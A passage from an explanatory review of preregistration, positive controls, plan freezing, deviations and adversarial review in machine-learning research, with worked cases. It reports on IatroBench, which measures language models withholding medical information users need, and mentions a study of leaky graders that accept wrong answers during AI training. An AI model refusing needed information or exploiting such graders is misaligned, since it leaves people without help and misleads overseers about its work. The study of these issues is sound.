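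Cacioli called that hypothesis "partially confirmed", although the stated criterion was all nine, with no allowance for partial success. One of the four hypotheses followed from another, so it could not have failed unless the other did too. Cacioli applied no correction across the hypotheses, reasoning that they answer separate questions. This is defensible if readers consider each hypothesis separately, but not if they count confirmations.

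### No null without a positive control

PCI Registered Reports asks authors to plan positive controls and other checks whose outcome doesn't depend on the hypothesis. It cites a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to look for signs of life on Earth. If the instruments had failed to detect life here, failing to detect it on another planet would have been little evidence that the planet was lifeless.

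Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cognition Lives*, made this a standing rule after two instruments in two days had been biased towards a null result. They were studying how an AI system should divide its computing effort. In one test they estimated how much a language model could gain by sampling more answers to the most important problems and taking a majority vote. Their estimator sampled from a stored pool of answers with replacement, which understated the gain where answers varied most and made a useful gain look impossible. A hurried repeat on 96 problems then overestimated the gain at 0.050, above the threshold of 0.04. The full run gave 0.0236, with an interval from 0.0150 to 0.0326, so the gain was real but too small to matter.

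In the other test, the team examined whether a small network's signals over all its reasoning steps predicted success better than the last signal alone. Their probe overfitted, which hid any such advantage, and they noticed only because it also missed a signal they had planted. After they recalibrated it, the probe could detect planted signals at the threshold, an improvement of 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. On the real data, the improvement was 0.0007, with an interval from −0.0065 to 0.0079. This null result is much more convincing than one from the overfitted probe would have been.

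The rule is "no null without a positive control", and the planted effect must be as small as the threshold, because detecting a huge one would show only that the code runs. In the constructed example, the researchers take practice activations with random labels and add a weak signal that an ideal probe could read with 55% accuracy. They then train a new probe and score it on 1,000 items, repeating this 20 times. An ideal probe would have about a 98% chance of detectably beating guessing in at least 15 of the 20 trials, while a probe that loses two percentage points of accuracy to overfitting would have only about a 2% chance.

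The rule can also prevent a team from reporting a result it wanted. Arrabal-Campos and colleagues left one claim undecided because the positive control failed, even though the registered test passed.

Software experiments can also produce a null result because the treatment never reached the model. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) reports that adding names, biographies and vocabulary to a transcription tool's prompt made no detectable difference to its error rate. The study included an audit, done after the experiment, to establish that the manipulation had taken place. A plan could require such an audit in advance.

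### Rehearsal, freeze and opening

Before the freeze, the researchers run the complete analysis on made-up data. Files with 600, 560 and 510 correct answers should produce the three verdicts in the table, and random labels should almost never produce "corroborated". *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics* checked its analysis code on mock data before the main runs of its AI agent studies. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* ran every analysis script on positive and negative controls. A bug found at this point takes an afternoon to fix, but if it turns up after the opening, the researchers have to repair the code while knowing which repair helps them.

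A rehearsal may also show that the main test isn't worth running. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) describes an early stage that ended before its planned test of causes inside a network, because the model had not passed a strict behavioural screen. Arrabal-Campos and colleagues call this kind of go/no-go measurement, which takes few resources, a kill-gate. They allowed at most three rounds of adjustment to each family of tasks before freezing its design.

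The researchers then freeze the plan, the code and the trained probe, with a timestamp that others can check, and open the new data once. PCI Registered Reports grades how new the data are on six levels. At the highest level, the data do not exist yet. At the next two, the data exist but the authors have had no access to them, which they can prove at the second level and only declare at the third. At the three lowest levels, the authors have access but declare, in descending order, that they have not looked at the data, have not seen the key variables, or have not run the planned analysis. The two lowest levels usually require extra protection, such as a stricter threshold or an analyst who works blind. Authors who already know the outcome are ineligible.

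### Three studies of simulated fluids

Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, went through this cycle three times in about two weeks, using one consumer graphics card. Modgil studied world models, which are networks that learn to predict how a scene will change. Such a network summarises each scene in a list of activations called a latent. Modgil tested whether a network has learned some physics if part of its latent tracks a physical quantity. The tests used simulated two-dimensional flow, where a computer can calculate the physical quantities exactly. The most important quantity was enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls.

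Modgil distinguished three properties that researchers often treat as the same. A quantity is decodable if a probe can read it from the latent. It is prominent if it dominates the latent's main directions, so someone could find it without labelled examples. It is steerable if moving the latent along some direction changes that quantity in the network's output without spoiling the rest of the output.

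In all three studies, Modgil committed the hypotheses, decision rules and analysis code to a public record before a frozen script opened the test data, which happened only once. In the last two, the data-loading code blocked access to the test set unless the evaluation script requested it and the registered plan was unchanged. Before the test data was opened, Modgil also recorded a hash of every trained network, a short string computed from a file that changes if the file changes. Each result in the paper is tagged as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc (from an analysis chosen after seeing the results it concerns). Confirmatory results that decide the verdict have a further label to distinguish them from those only reported alongside.

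Study 1 tested a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that predicts its own future latent rather than the future image. The main criterion required a large gain over an untrained copy on at least three of five quantities, including the share of the area where rotation dominates. A gain was large if the trained network explained an additional 0.20 of the variation or half of what the untrained copy left unexplained. Modgil added the rotation requirement before training because a network could improve on the other quantities by registering only the strength of the flow, not its shape.

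| Share of variation explained | JEPA | Untrained | JEPA on artificial dynamics | Network that never sees time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enstrophy | 0.930 | 0.727 | 0.956 | 0.973 |
| Palinstrophy (how sharply the swirl varies in space) | 0.746 | 0.437 | 0.802 | 0.900 |
| Number of vortices | 0.752 | 0.531 | 0.789 | 0.842 |
| Area where rotation dominates | 0.507 | 0.456 | 0.504 | 0.673 |
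| Energy loss to viscosity | 0.176 | 0.134 | 0.178 | 0.191 |

The JEPA made a large enough gain on the first three quantities but not on the compulsory one. It also failed two further criteria, on viscosity and on the prominence of enstrophy, so the registered verdict was "not supported". The controls in the last two columns support this verdict. One learned from artificial dynamics that obey no fluid physics and the other from single frames, yet both did about as well as the JEPA or better. Without the compulsory condition, the JEPA would have earned "partially supported", but both controls would have met the same criterion.

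The comparison is imperfect because the artificial dynamics change more slowly and are easier to predict, and because the network without temporal information was trained on shifted and rotated images, while the JEPA was not. Still, the high probe scores are not evidence that the JEPA learned physics.

Study 2 followed up an unpredicted result from Study 1. One of the comparison networks, which predicted the image itself, had a prominent enstrophy direction (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.51 for the untrained network). Modgil stopped using the old test sets, generated new data and set a kill-gate, which required the result to hold both on the new data and on flows that all started with the same energy. It held on both. Contrary to the obvious explanation, predicting the future was unnecessary, because networks that only reproduced the present frame made enstrophy just as prominent. Adding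 VICReg, a regulariser that keeps the latent's numbers varied and uncorrelated, removed most of the effect. The JEPA in Study 1 had used VICReg, which might explain its poor result.

From this exploration Modgil formed two main hypotheses and tested them on a sealed set with newly trained networks. The first was that reproducing the image makes enstrophy prominent. This held easily, with correlations of 0.86 for networks that reproduced the fluid's velocity and 0.80 for those that reproduced its vorticity (local spin), against 0.38 for untrained networks. The second was that VICReg lowers the correlation by at least 0.20 in both cases. The correlation fell by 0.34 for velocity but only 0.15 for vorticity (interval 0.105 to 0.193), so the verdict was "partially supported".

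The networks from the exploratory stage would have passed on the same sealed data, with a drop of 0.26 for vorticity. This is the paper's best argument for training new networks as well as collecting new data. It also shows that the intervals are too narrow, because they account for variation between samples of flows but not between training runs. VICReg made the reproduced images about 25 times worse, an unresolved confound that may by itself have made enstrophy less prominent.

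VICReg made enstrophy less prominent in these image-reproducing networks, but it also made enstrophy easier for a probe to read. The share of variation explained rose from 0.86 to 0.93 for velocity and from 0.81 to 0.96 for vorticity. This contrast shaped the next study, in which Modgil asked whether prominence or readability gave any control over the output.

Modgil took 21 networks from the earlier exploration and pushed their latents along 84 candidate directions, none of which changed the output by even the modest minimum then required. A direction trained to read the flow's spectral shape (how its energy divides between large and small swirls) gave correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but an untrained network's latent gave 0.96, so the high score was weak evidence of learning. Pushing the latent along the trained direction barely changed the image. The rest of the network may not have used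 this information, or may also have received it by another route. This is the finding in the paper's title, but Modgil tags it as exploratory.

In Study 3, Modgil tried to build the missing control. He redesigned the network so that information about the flow's overall strength, or loudness, could reach the output only through a code of eight numbers. The other pathway carried a deliberately blurred copy of the spectral shape. Following Study 2, Modgil applied VICReg to the main latent but not to the new code. He wanted to find two "dials" in the code, one for loudness and one for shape, without using labels.

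This design took many attempts, and the criteria changed along the way. Modgil doubled the minimum effect and added a check for checkerboard patterns in the image, which disqualified some earlier successes. Modgil also chose the rule for finding the shape dial after seeing results. The rule worked for all three trained networks in exploration, but a rule chosen this way needs a new test.

The registered plan specified five new networks and required both dials to work in at least four of them. Three would count as partial support, and two or fewer as failure. All five had a working loudness dial, but only three had a working shape dial, so the result was again "partially supported". The plan also included the wording for this result, that the design works "in most, but not reliably in all, training runs". None of the six control networks had a shape dial. Three of them were trained without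 the blurring, which supports the idea that the blurring matters.

One of the two failed networks failed narrowly, because its shape dial missed a single tolerance for realistic output on one of two test sets. An alternative rule for finding the dial, registered as secondary, also succeeded in three of five networks, but not the same three. Between them, the two rules found a shape dial in all five networks and in none of the controls. Modgil reports this combined result as post hoc and gives it no weight in the verdict, since it allows each network two attempts. To check a processing step in one of the successful networks, Modgil used exploratory data, because rerunning the network on the sealed data would have meant opening that data twice.

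Five networks were too few for a firm answer either way. A design that works in 80% of training runs would fall short of a four-out-of-five threshold about a quarter of the time. Three successes in five give a 95% interval for the success rate of 15% to 95%. Modgil proposes repeating the test with one rule and at least ten new networks, but notes that even eight successes in ten would leave an interval of 44% to 97%.

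## What makes a freeze believable, and what happens when the plan is broken?

Modgil's verdicts count as confirmatory only if the plans came before the results. Any author can claim this, so to check it, a reader needs a record that the author could not have made or altered later.

### What each kind of record shows

The weakest record is a private log, such as a dated note on the researcher's own computer. It helps the researcher remember what they predicted, but it gives outsiders no evidence because the researcher could change both the note and its date.

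A commit is a saved version of a project in a version-control system such as Git. Git gives each commit a hash computed from the files, the date, the author's message and the previous commit's hash. Changing a file in an old commit changes that commit's hash and all later ones, so anyone with an earlier copy of the project can see the difference. But the date comes from the author's computer, and an author who has not yet shared the project can rebuild its history with any dates they like. A commit is therefore good evidence of timing only from the moment someone else has a copy.

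Researchers can also publish a hash of their plan, keep the plan itself secret, and release it with the results. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same number. Readers can therefore recompute the hash to confirm that the plan hasn't changed. But a hash doesn't show when it was computed, so one first published with the results isn't evidence that the plan was written before them.

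In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) measured how much less training data a network needs when its designer builds in a symmetry of the task, such as the fact that rotating the input leaves the answer unchanged. Adly hashed the study's configuration, and the software checked the hash each time it started. Adly points out that this shows the released configuration matches the data, but not that it existed before the data. Adly had not deposited the design with an outside registry and, partly for this reason, calls the study exploratory.

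Outside archives and registries supply the missing date. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, stores dated snapshots of code repositories. A registry such as the Open Science Framework keeps a dated copy of the plan that the authors cannot edit. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) report four preregistered studies of harnesses, which are the prompts, settings and answer-reading code around a language model. They registered the plan for the fourth study on the Open Science Framework and froze it in a commit four minutes later, but the registration became public only when they posted the results.

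| Record | What an outsider can conclude | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private log | Nothing beyond the author's word | Whether the author rewrote it |
| Commit | The files have not changed since someone else obtained a copy | When the author wrote them |
| Hash released with the results | The released file matches the hash | When the author wrote the file |
| Hash published in advance | The file existed by that date | Whether the author published several hashes and revealed one |
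| Archive snapshot | The code existed in this form by the archive's date | Whether the author already had results |
| Public registry entry | The plan existed by the registry's date, and so did the project | Whether the author already had results |

Labels can hide these differences. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, calls a study of how small language models repair faulty code "internally preregistered". A reader cannot tell from that phrase alone whether anyone outside the project could confirm when the plan was frozen.

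*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) combined several kinds of record. The study trained 60 small systems, each of which runs the same language model four times in a row and passes learned vectors from one step to the next. It tested whether a system handles new combinations of arithmetic operations better if each step can read only its own part of the instructions. Before drawing any random seeds, Marincat hashed 38 files of code and decision rules and put them in a public repository, which Software Heritage archived on 11 September 2026. The seeds then determined the arithmetic task. A second snapshot, taken before training, recorded the seeds and the expected size of each test set.

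### What no record can show

These records give the plan a date, but they don't show what the author already knew when writing it. A researcher could run an entire study in private, write a plan to fit the outcome, register it and run the study again. With human participants, the second run would need new people, who might behave differently, but a computer experiment with the same seeds can often reproduce the first result exactly.

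Running a study before registering it can also take very little time. Adly's full experiment of 5,600 training runs took about 90 minutes on one graphics card. At that speed, someone could repeat the study with 20 sets of seeds in about 30 hours and register whichever set gave a false positive. Nothing suggests that Adly did this, but no hash, commit or registry entry would reveal it.

Drawing the seeds after the freeze, as Marincat did, makes such a rehearsal useless, because the final task does not exist before then. Readers must still trust that the author drew only one set. A plan could remove this doubt by taking the seeds from a public source the author does not control, such as the winning numbers of a named future lottery. Thomas and colleagues' proposal to wait for the next language model works similarly.

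### Changes that the plan allows for

Even a well-documented plan may be wrong or impossible to follow. In *RegCheck*, Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) cite Lakens (2024) on when and how to deviate, and note that some deviations are trivial while others seriously affect a test's severity, roughly its capacity to expose a false claim. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the researchers would have made the same change if the results had pointed the other way, and whether the change gave the hypothesis an extra chance to succeed. A change can even improve a test, for instance by replacing a measure that could not have answered the question.

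A problem during a study is easiest to handle if the plan already contains a rule for it. During Xu and Chen's second study, their account ran out of money and the computing platform shut down their rented machine. They moved the unfinished tests to another graphics card of the same type. Their plan included a rule for changing cards, so they repeated a consistency check and reran 900 earlier requests for each of three models. The outputs were identical, token for token. Without the rule, they would already have had some of the results when deciding how much checking was enough.

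Changes made before anyone opens the confirmatory data do little harm, even if they break a rule. Xu and Chen had promised that the outputs of the pilot for their fourth study would not change the hypotheses, but they added a comparison because of what the pilot showed. They recorded the change two days before registering the plan and kept the pilot data out of the main study, so the new hypothesis was still tested on new data.

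### Corrections after the results

A correction made after researchers have seen the results is more convincing if the frozen plan determines what it must be. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) used published evaluation records to examine, question by question, whether language models still give the same answers after compression, which makes them cheaper to run. Each frozen file has a section for dated amendments, which state whether anyone had inspected results before the decision. Singh had looked at two pairs of models before registering the plan, which names them and excludes their 99 comparisons from the headline figures.

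The plan also required an independent spot-check. Singh recomputed ten comparisons from the raw data, using new code written from the protocol, and all 262 values matched. But the check also showed that the original program had wrongly left out hundreds of other comparisons. It had not tried older evaluation runs when the newest did not match, as the registered plan required, and it could not read a newer file format. Fixing both faults raised the number of comparisons from 1,155 to 1,707. In the older of the two data sources, the share of comparisons with a detectable difference rose from 17.5% to 26.5%.

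Singh made this repair after seeing results and says so. The repair still improved the study because it brought the analysis closer to the registered plan, whereas rerunning the original program would have reproduced the mistake.

Another of Singh's decisions shows how an ambiguous plan can leave a forking path open. Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, checking whether each evaluation had used enough questions to establish this within a margin of two percentage points. The plan said Singh would also use "the claim's own margin when it states one".

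Singh first applied a two-point margin to every evaluation and found that 1 of 12 was too small. Singh then reread the clause and treated the difference each source had measured as its "own margin", which raised the count to five. A further ruling reduced it to four, and that figure stayed public for ten days. An amendment dated 31 July 2026 withdrew this reading because no source had stated a margin, and a measured difference is not a tolerance chosen in advance. The count is now 1 of 11. The freeze did not prevent the higher count of four from being published, but the dated amendments show readers how it arose.

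Marincat's correction was smaller, but it came after a more serious breach. The plan required all 60 societies to finish training before anyone evaluated them on the main test. The software evaluated each society as soon as it was ready, so 59 of the 60 evaluations happened too early, and Marincat saw summaries of the results. The program that compiles the results then stopped because the archived plan listed 1,224 cases for one diagnostic test, while the frozen evaluation code used 2,448. An old formula had counted two phrasings of each question instead of four. Marincat corrected the number and ran the verdict program 33 seconds after recording the change.

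The correction changed no score, and the frozen specification already implied the right number. The early look at the results matters more, because someone who sees results as they arrive can stop early, drop a condition or retrain disappointing systems. Marincat fixed the number of societies in advance and reports rerunning systems only after logged infrastructure failures. But some records of the checks on the rented machines are missing, so readers have to take those checks on trust.

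This matters more when the result is close to its threshold. For the main hypothesis, masked societies had to beat their unmasked counterparts by at least 0.20 in accuracy in 11 of 12 pairs. All 12 did, with a median advantage of about 0.85 and a minimum of 0.39. An early look is unlikely to explain such a gap. Marincat's previous study had failed because one median accuracy was 0.6988 and the threshold was 0.70. One favourable rerun could have changed that verdict.

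### Relabelling a result

Sometimes a deviation improves the measurement, but the result can no longer count as confirmatory. Adly was testing a theory that the data a network needs should fall in proportion to the number of rotations built into it. On a log-log plot, this predicts a slope of −1 for a network with the rotations built in and 0 for an ordinary one. But the task became harder as the number of rotations grew, and the measured slopes were +0.62 and +1.90. Adly therefore switched to the difference between the slopes, which the theory predicts to be 1 and which was 1.28.

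The new measure is better than the planned one because it cancels out any difficulty that affects both networks equally. But Adly chose it after seeing the slopes, and concedes that the data may have influenced the choice. Further checks support this caution. An interval that allows for variation between training runs goes from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with finer steps in the amount of data gave −0.82, with an even wider interval. Adly leaves confirmation to a registered replication with new seeds.

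Xu and Chen relabelled an entire study over a much smaller lapse. Their fourth study tested whether harnesses neglect the rarer of two answers when an automated search tunes them on data where the other answer makes up 80% of cases. The plan required them to hash every request and log the hashes before sending the first request on the held-out data. Their software instead hashed each batch just before sending it and stored the hashes on the rented machine. Xu and Chen disclosed this in an addendum before opening the held-out data, but did not classify it as a deviation.

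After Xu and Chen had read the results, a review by Codex, an AI coding tool, found that this was a deviation under their own rules, and that any recorded deviation made every claim merely descriptive. They accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but 5 of 12 claims lost the label "criteria met". In all four combinations of model and task, harnesses tuned on unbalanced data still recognised fewer cases of the rarer answer, by 12 to 18 percentage points. Xu and Chen report these figures without a verdict and note that they adopted the stricter reading after seeing the results.

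The penalty seems out of proportion. Logging the hashes in advance would have let outsiders confirm that no request changed after the first answers arrived. Without that log, the record is weaker, but nothing suggests that any request changed. Such a strict rule also gives authors a reason to call a deviation something else. A milder rule could withdraw only the verdicts that a lapse might have affected, although the authors would then have to decide which those were after seeing the results. İşcan instead separates the statistical verdict from the audit verdict. If an audit fails, the original verdict stays on record and the amendment appears beside it.

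### When the departure decides the result

Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, went further than most authors by publishing a table that sets each registered test beside the one actually run. The study asked whether language models withhold medical information that a user needs. A scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated each answer for harm by omission, from 0 (none) to 4 (complete refusal to engage). The first of eight hypotheses was that the median score of each of six models would exceed 0.5. The main departures were:

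| Part of the study | Registered | Done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data, all hypotheses | Score every response from the main run; use no pilot data | 785 scores, of which 540 came from a pilot |
| First hypothesis | Average the scores for each medical scenario; leave out empty answers | Used single responses; gave empty answers the worst score |
| Fourth hypothesis | Permutation test comparing models with more and less safety training | Described the patterns without a test |
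| Check on the scoring | Compare the scoring model with physicians; revise its prompt if agreement is low | Not run |

The change to the first hypothesis determines whether GPT-5.2 passes. In the analysis Gringras ran, all six models pass, and the p-value for GPT-5.2 is about 0.00003. Under the registered analysis it is 0.08, so GPT-5.2 fails and the other five pass. Of GPT-5.2's 125 scored answers, 18 were empty, and leaving them out lowers its mean score from 1.13 to 0.64.

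The registered rule also seems the better one. In the main run, 85 of GPT-5.2's 86 empty answers had used the whole output limit, which suggests they were technical failures rather than withheld advice. With empty answers excluded, GPT-5.2 withholds more from patients than from doctors (a gap of +0.41), as the other five models do. Counting them reverses the sign of the gap (−0.52), so that GPT-5.2 appears to withhold more from doctors.

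The missing check on the scoring could matter even more, because the scoring model's ratings are the primary measure for the whole study. Physicians rated 100 answers, but the scoring model had rated only seven of these. On those seven, its mean score was 1.43, while the two physicians' means were 0.14 and 0.00. Seven answers are too few to establish a bias, but the difference is large. Gringras lists the tests of five hypotheses as identical to the registered ones, but these tests also depend on the model's scores and on a dataset that differs from the registered one. Counting the tests listed as identical would therefore overstate how closely the study followed its plan.

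### Comparing plans with papers

Readers know about these departures because the authors disclosed them. Studies in several other fields have found that authors often don't disclose departures and that reviewers seldom check for them. Cummins and colleagues cite a 2013 survey of reviewers for medical journals in which only 34.3% had examined a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. They attribute this mainly to the work involved, and built RegCheck, a free, open-source tool, to reduce it.

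The user gives RegCheck a registration and a paper, and chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome. RegCheck splits both documents into short passages and finds the most relevant ones by similar meaning and keywords. A language model then reads these passages and judges each item as a deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. By default, it judges each item in a separate request, so a mistake on one does not influence the next. Every judgement links to exact quotations, which the user can check.

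Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. Its registration excludes patients whose kidney function is below 30 millilitres per minute, but the paper gives the limit as 45. The primary outcome has also changed, from the average change in blood sugar to the share of patients below a target. RegCheck marks both as deviations and leaves the user to judge whether they matter.

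RegCheck's developers have not yet published a measured accuracy for the tool. They say it was generally very accurate in their informal testing, but warn that it can miss deviations and report false ones. A formal evaluation is under way. Experts often disagree about what counts as a deviation, so the evaluation will mainly judge whether RegCheck agrees with human raters at least as well as they agree with one another. The team also plans to test it on artificial documents with planted inconsistencies.

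The evaluation covers psychology, medicine and economics, so its results may not carry over to machine learning, where many of the important details are in code and logs. RegCheck could probably detect a change like Gringras's treatment of empty answers, since both the rule and the departure can be stated in a sentence. It could not have discovered Marincat's early evaluations from the plan and a paper that did not mention them, because the evidence was in the files' timestamps. Cummins and colleagues are extending RegCheck to compare analysis code with the planned analysis.

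## How does adversarial review find confounds in an analysis pipeline, and what does it miss?

Comparing a paper with its plan shows whether the researchers did what they planned, but not whether their analysis pipeline worked. If a program silently discards half of one condition's answers, a preregistered test can be run exactly as planned and still give the wrong result. Adversarial reviewers try to catch such faults, usually by looking for a more mundane explanation that would produce the same numbers.

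Physicists have long used a related practice called blind analysis, in which a team hides its result from itself until it has finished checking the analysis. One method is to add a secret number to every measurement. Hiding the result keeps researchers from ending their search for bugs as soon as the answer looks right. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave teams secretly put a fake signal into the detectors. Their colleagues analysed it and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was a test.

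In an adversarial collaboration, a format that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, scientists who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. In 2020 one group of psychologists paid five colleagues to act as a "red team" and look for errors in a study before publication. Machine learning researchers mostly follow the red-team approach, but they often use AI models to look for errors, which can rerun an entire analysis for a few dollars.

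### What a reviewer checks

A reviewer usually starts by recomputing the reported numbers from the raw records with new code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is a preregistered study of automatic graders that accept wrong answers during AI training. Separate model instances that saw only the raw data recomputed several of the study's main figures, and the team removed any number that failed the check.

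Recomputing catches slips in calculation and reporting, but it cannot catch a wrong number in the raw records. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured this limit by planting faults in 74 small research reports. In 49 of them, the report, the results file and the log disagreed, and a program that traced each number to its source flagged all 49. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared everywhere, and the program flagged none. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. It also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be correct, and 8 of those flags pointed to real mistakes in how the reports were put together.

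The hypothetical probe from earlier can illustrate most of the other checks. It correctly classified 600 of 1,000 new sentences as true or false, which was enough to corroborate the claim that its accuracy exceeds 55%.

The reviewer looks for leaks by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole pipeline, including any search for the best settings. Accuracy should fall to 50%, because shuffling destroys any real link between activations and truth. Accuracy would have stayed close to 60% in the example's exploratory stage, because the researchers reported the best of 312 probes. But shuffling cannot expose a confound, because it also destroys the link between the label and the confound.

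For that, the reviewer has to match the conditions. Suppose the people who wrote the 1,000 sentences had not kept their lengths equal, and the probe simply calls every long sentence true:

| | Long sentences | Short sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 300, all classified correctly | 200, all classified wrongly |
| False | 200, all classified wrongly | 300, all classified correctly |

The probe gets 600 right, or 60%. If the reviewer gives the four groups equal weight, its accuracy falls to 50%, which shows that the higher figure depended on the groups' unequal sizes. The reviewer can also separate two explanations by swapping settings. If two models ran with different settings, the reviewer exchanges them and checks whether the difference in results follows the model or the settings.

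The reviewer also looks for test items with copies, near-copies or closely related items in the training data. Empty, rejected and cut-off outputs need a separate count for each condition, because failures concentrated in one condition can create an effect, while evenly spread failures mostly add noise.

A reviewer can also check that the manipulation reached the model. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) changed the format of test questions to see whether models' scores moved. On two benchmarks, every question reached the models unchanged, because the scoring program built its prompts in a file that did not apply the new format. A check of a different file had suggested that under 2% of the questions were unchanged.

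Finally, the reviewer recomputes the intervals, treating topics rather than sentences as independent. Suppose the 1,000 sentences cover 50 topics, with 20 sentences each, and the probe tends to do well or badly on a whole topic. If each topic has m sentences and the correlation between results within a topic is ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.1 the factor is 2.9, so the 1,000 sentences carry as much information as about 345 independent ones. The 95% interval widens from 57.0–63.0% to 54.8–65.2%. Because it now includes 55%, the verdict changes from "corroborated" to "inconclusive".

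Many faults are simple. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026), a study of 124,000 peer reviews, lists seven withdrawn findings, four dropped after adversarial re-testing and three after a missing control was added. A search pattern meant to count numerical results had matched the names of models, and one apparent effect came from the size of author teams. The project now requires every word-matching measure to print its twenty most frequent matches in context before anyone interprets it.

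### A truncated reply and a p-value of 9.5 × 10^-66

Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, describes how review overturned a preregistered result that looked overwhelming. Otterson graded AI-written software tests by mutation testing, in which a program makes small, deliberate changes to working code, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant.

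One model, the Tester, wrote an initial set of tests. A second, the Critic, saw the surviving mutants and wrote tests to kill them, for up to four rounds. The Tester was always Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the Critic was either the same model or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. One hypothesis was that a Critic from a different company would kill more of the mutants that the Tester had missed.

The study had unusually strong safeguards. Before any paid run, the plan fixed the hypotheses, the five Python programs, the statistical test and the criteria for success. The software would not start if the plan had changed. No model graded another's work, because running a test shows whether it kills a mutant.

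The first analysis found 217 mutants that died only in the condition with the OpenAI Critic and none that died only in the condition with the Anthropic Critic. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the probability of such a one-sided split would be 2 × 0.5^217, or 9.5 × 10^-66. The result was in the predicted direction and met the registered criterion. Otterson points out that publishing it would not have broken any rule.

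An adversarial review of the finished analysis then investigated why certain rounds by the Anthropic Critic had failed. The software limited Claude's replies to 16,000 tokens but set no limit for the OpenAI model. Claude wrote longer replies, so some were cut off. The software rejected these incomplete replies, credited them with no kills and logged a reason unrelated to length. The earlier automatic checks had missed the problem because nothing crashed.

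Of the 217 mutants, 185 came from one program and 32 from another. Otterson raised the limit, added a check that reports any reply that reaches it, and tried to repeat the four affected runs. In the program with 32, both conditions now killed 68 of 69 mutants, so the difference disappeared. In the program with 185, the repeat run froze on every attempt, and Otterson recorded it as missing under a stopping rule written before the last attempt. The other four programs gave a split of 5 to 0, with all five from a single program, and a p-value of 0.0625.

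The original p-value would have been far too small even without the truncation, because mutants in the same program are not independent. One rejected reply can lose dozens at once. With the program as the unit of analysis, the original result is two wins, no losses and some ties, and a two-sided test gives p = 0.5.

A second fault was still in the first full draft of the paper, which claimed that adding a Critic kills more mutants than using the Tester alone because 105 mutants died only with the Critic and none only without it. A model from another family reviewed the draft and found a confound that the author and reviewers from the original family had missed. Each condition had started with its own newly written set of tests, and these sets varied greatly. On one program, repeated attempts by the same Tester had killed 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 mutants, so a condition could kill more mutants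 by starting with better tests.

Otterson ran a second experiment rather than soften the claim, and published the plan before writing the software. The Tester wrote 20 sets of tests, five for each of four programs. Otterson froze each set, and both Critics started from the same copy. On average, the Anthropic Critic killed 78% of the mutants that the frozen tests had missed (interval 59% to 94%). This is good evidence that the Critic helps, at least on these four programs.

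The OpenAI Critic's average was 18 percentage points higher (interval 4 to 35), but the plan had labelled this comparison a pilot and specified no verdict for it. One of the 20 sets accounted for 39 of the 66 extra kills. In that set Claude had hit the new limit of 32,000 tokens, and this time the software recorded the truncation. Leaving that set out reduces the gap to 13 points. The software still cannot detect a truncated reply from the OpenAI model, because it sets no limit for that model.

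The runs that counted cost $4.23 in the first experiment and $15.34 in the second, which is low enough that the main obstacle to removing a confound is noticing it.

### Word overlap

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) studied software that judges whether two texts mean the same thing. The software converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding and measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. Frias compared each of 20 instructions with a rewrite that reversed its meaning and another that kept the meaning in different words. In all 180 comparisons, across nine embedding setups, the reversal changed the embedding less than the faithful rewrite did, which made it look as if embeddings did not capture meaning.

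People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, whereas a faithful rewrite replaces nearly all the words. The Jaccard index measures word overlap by dividing the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words in both together. "Withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" share three of five distinct words, so their index is 0.6. In this comparison, reversals averaged about 0.72 and faithful rewrites about 0.06.

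AI agents acting as adversarial reviewers found that one of the study's main claims confounded meaning with overlap, and Frias withdrew it. Frias had missed the confound despite having built a matched dataset to expose it in other people's work. The dataset contains four versions of each instruction, which combine the same or opposite meaning with high or low overlap. With overlap matched, reversals changed the embedding *more* than faithful rewrites in 29 of 36 comparisons.

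A practical finding survived the review. A check in a deployed system approved all 71 edits, of which 56 changed an instruction's meaning and 15 were harmless.

### Flights in both training and test data

*Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (Shulman, 2026) examines leakage between splits. Networks that predict the motion of a small drone often learn from short windows cut from longer flight recordings. If researchers divide the windows at random, pieces of the same flight end up in both the training and the test data. In an exploratory experiment with ten random seeds, this overlap seemed to make the networks look much more accurate than they were.

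Independent review found five problems with that experiment:

- The two conditions had training sets of different sizes.
- The validation data could include flights from the test set.
- The study had added seeds after the first results.
- A control intended to hide the drone's absolute position also hid how far it was from its target.
- Predictions that went badly off course dropped out of the average.

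Shulman used the old experiment only to generate hypotheses, locked a new plan and trained networks with 20 new seeds. Both conditions now used 16,000 training windows and the same validation data. In the contaminated condition, 4,000 of the training windows came from the 26 test flights. Any prediction error over two metres counted as two metres.

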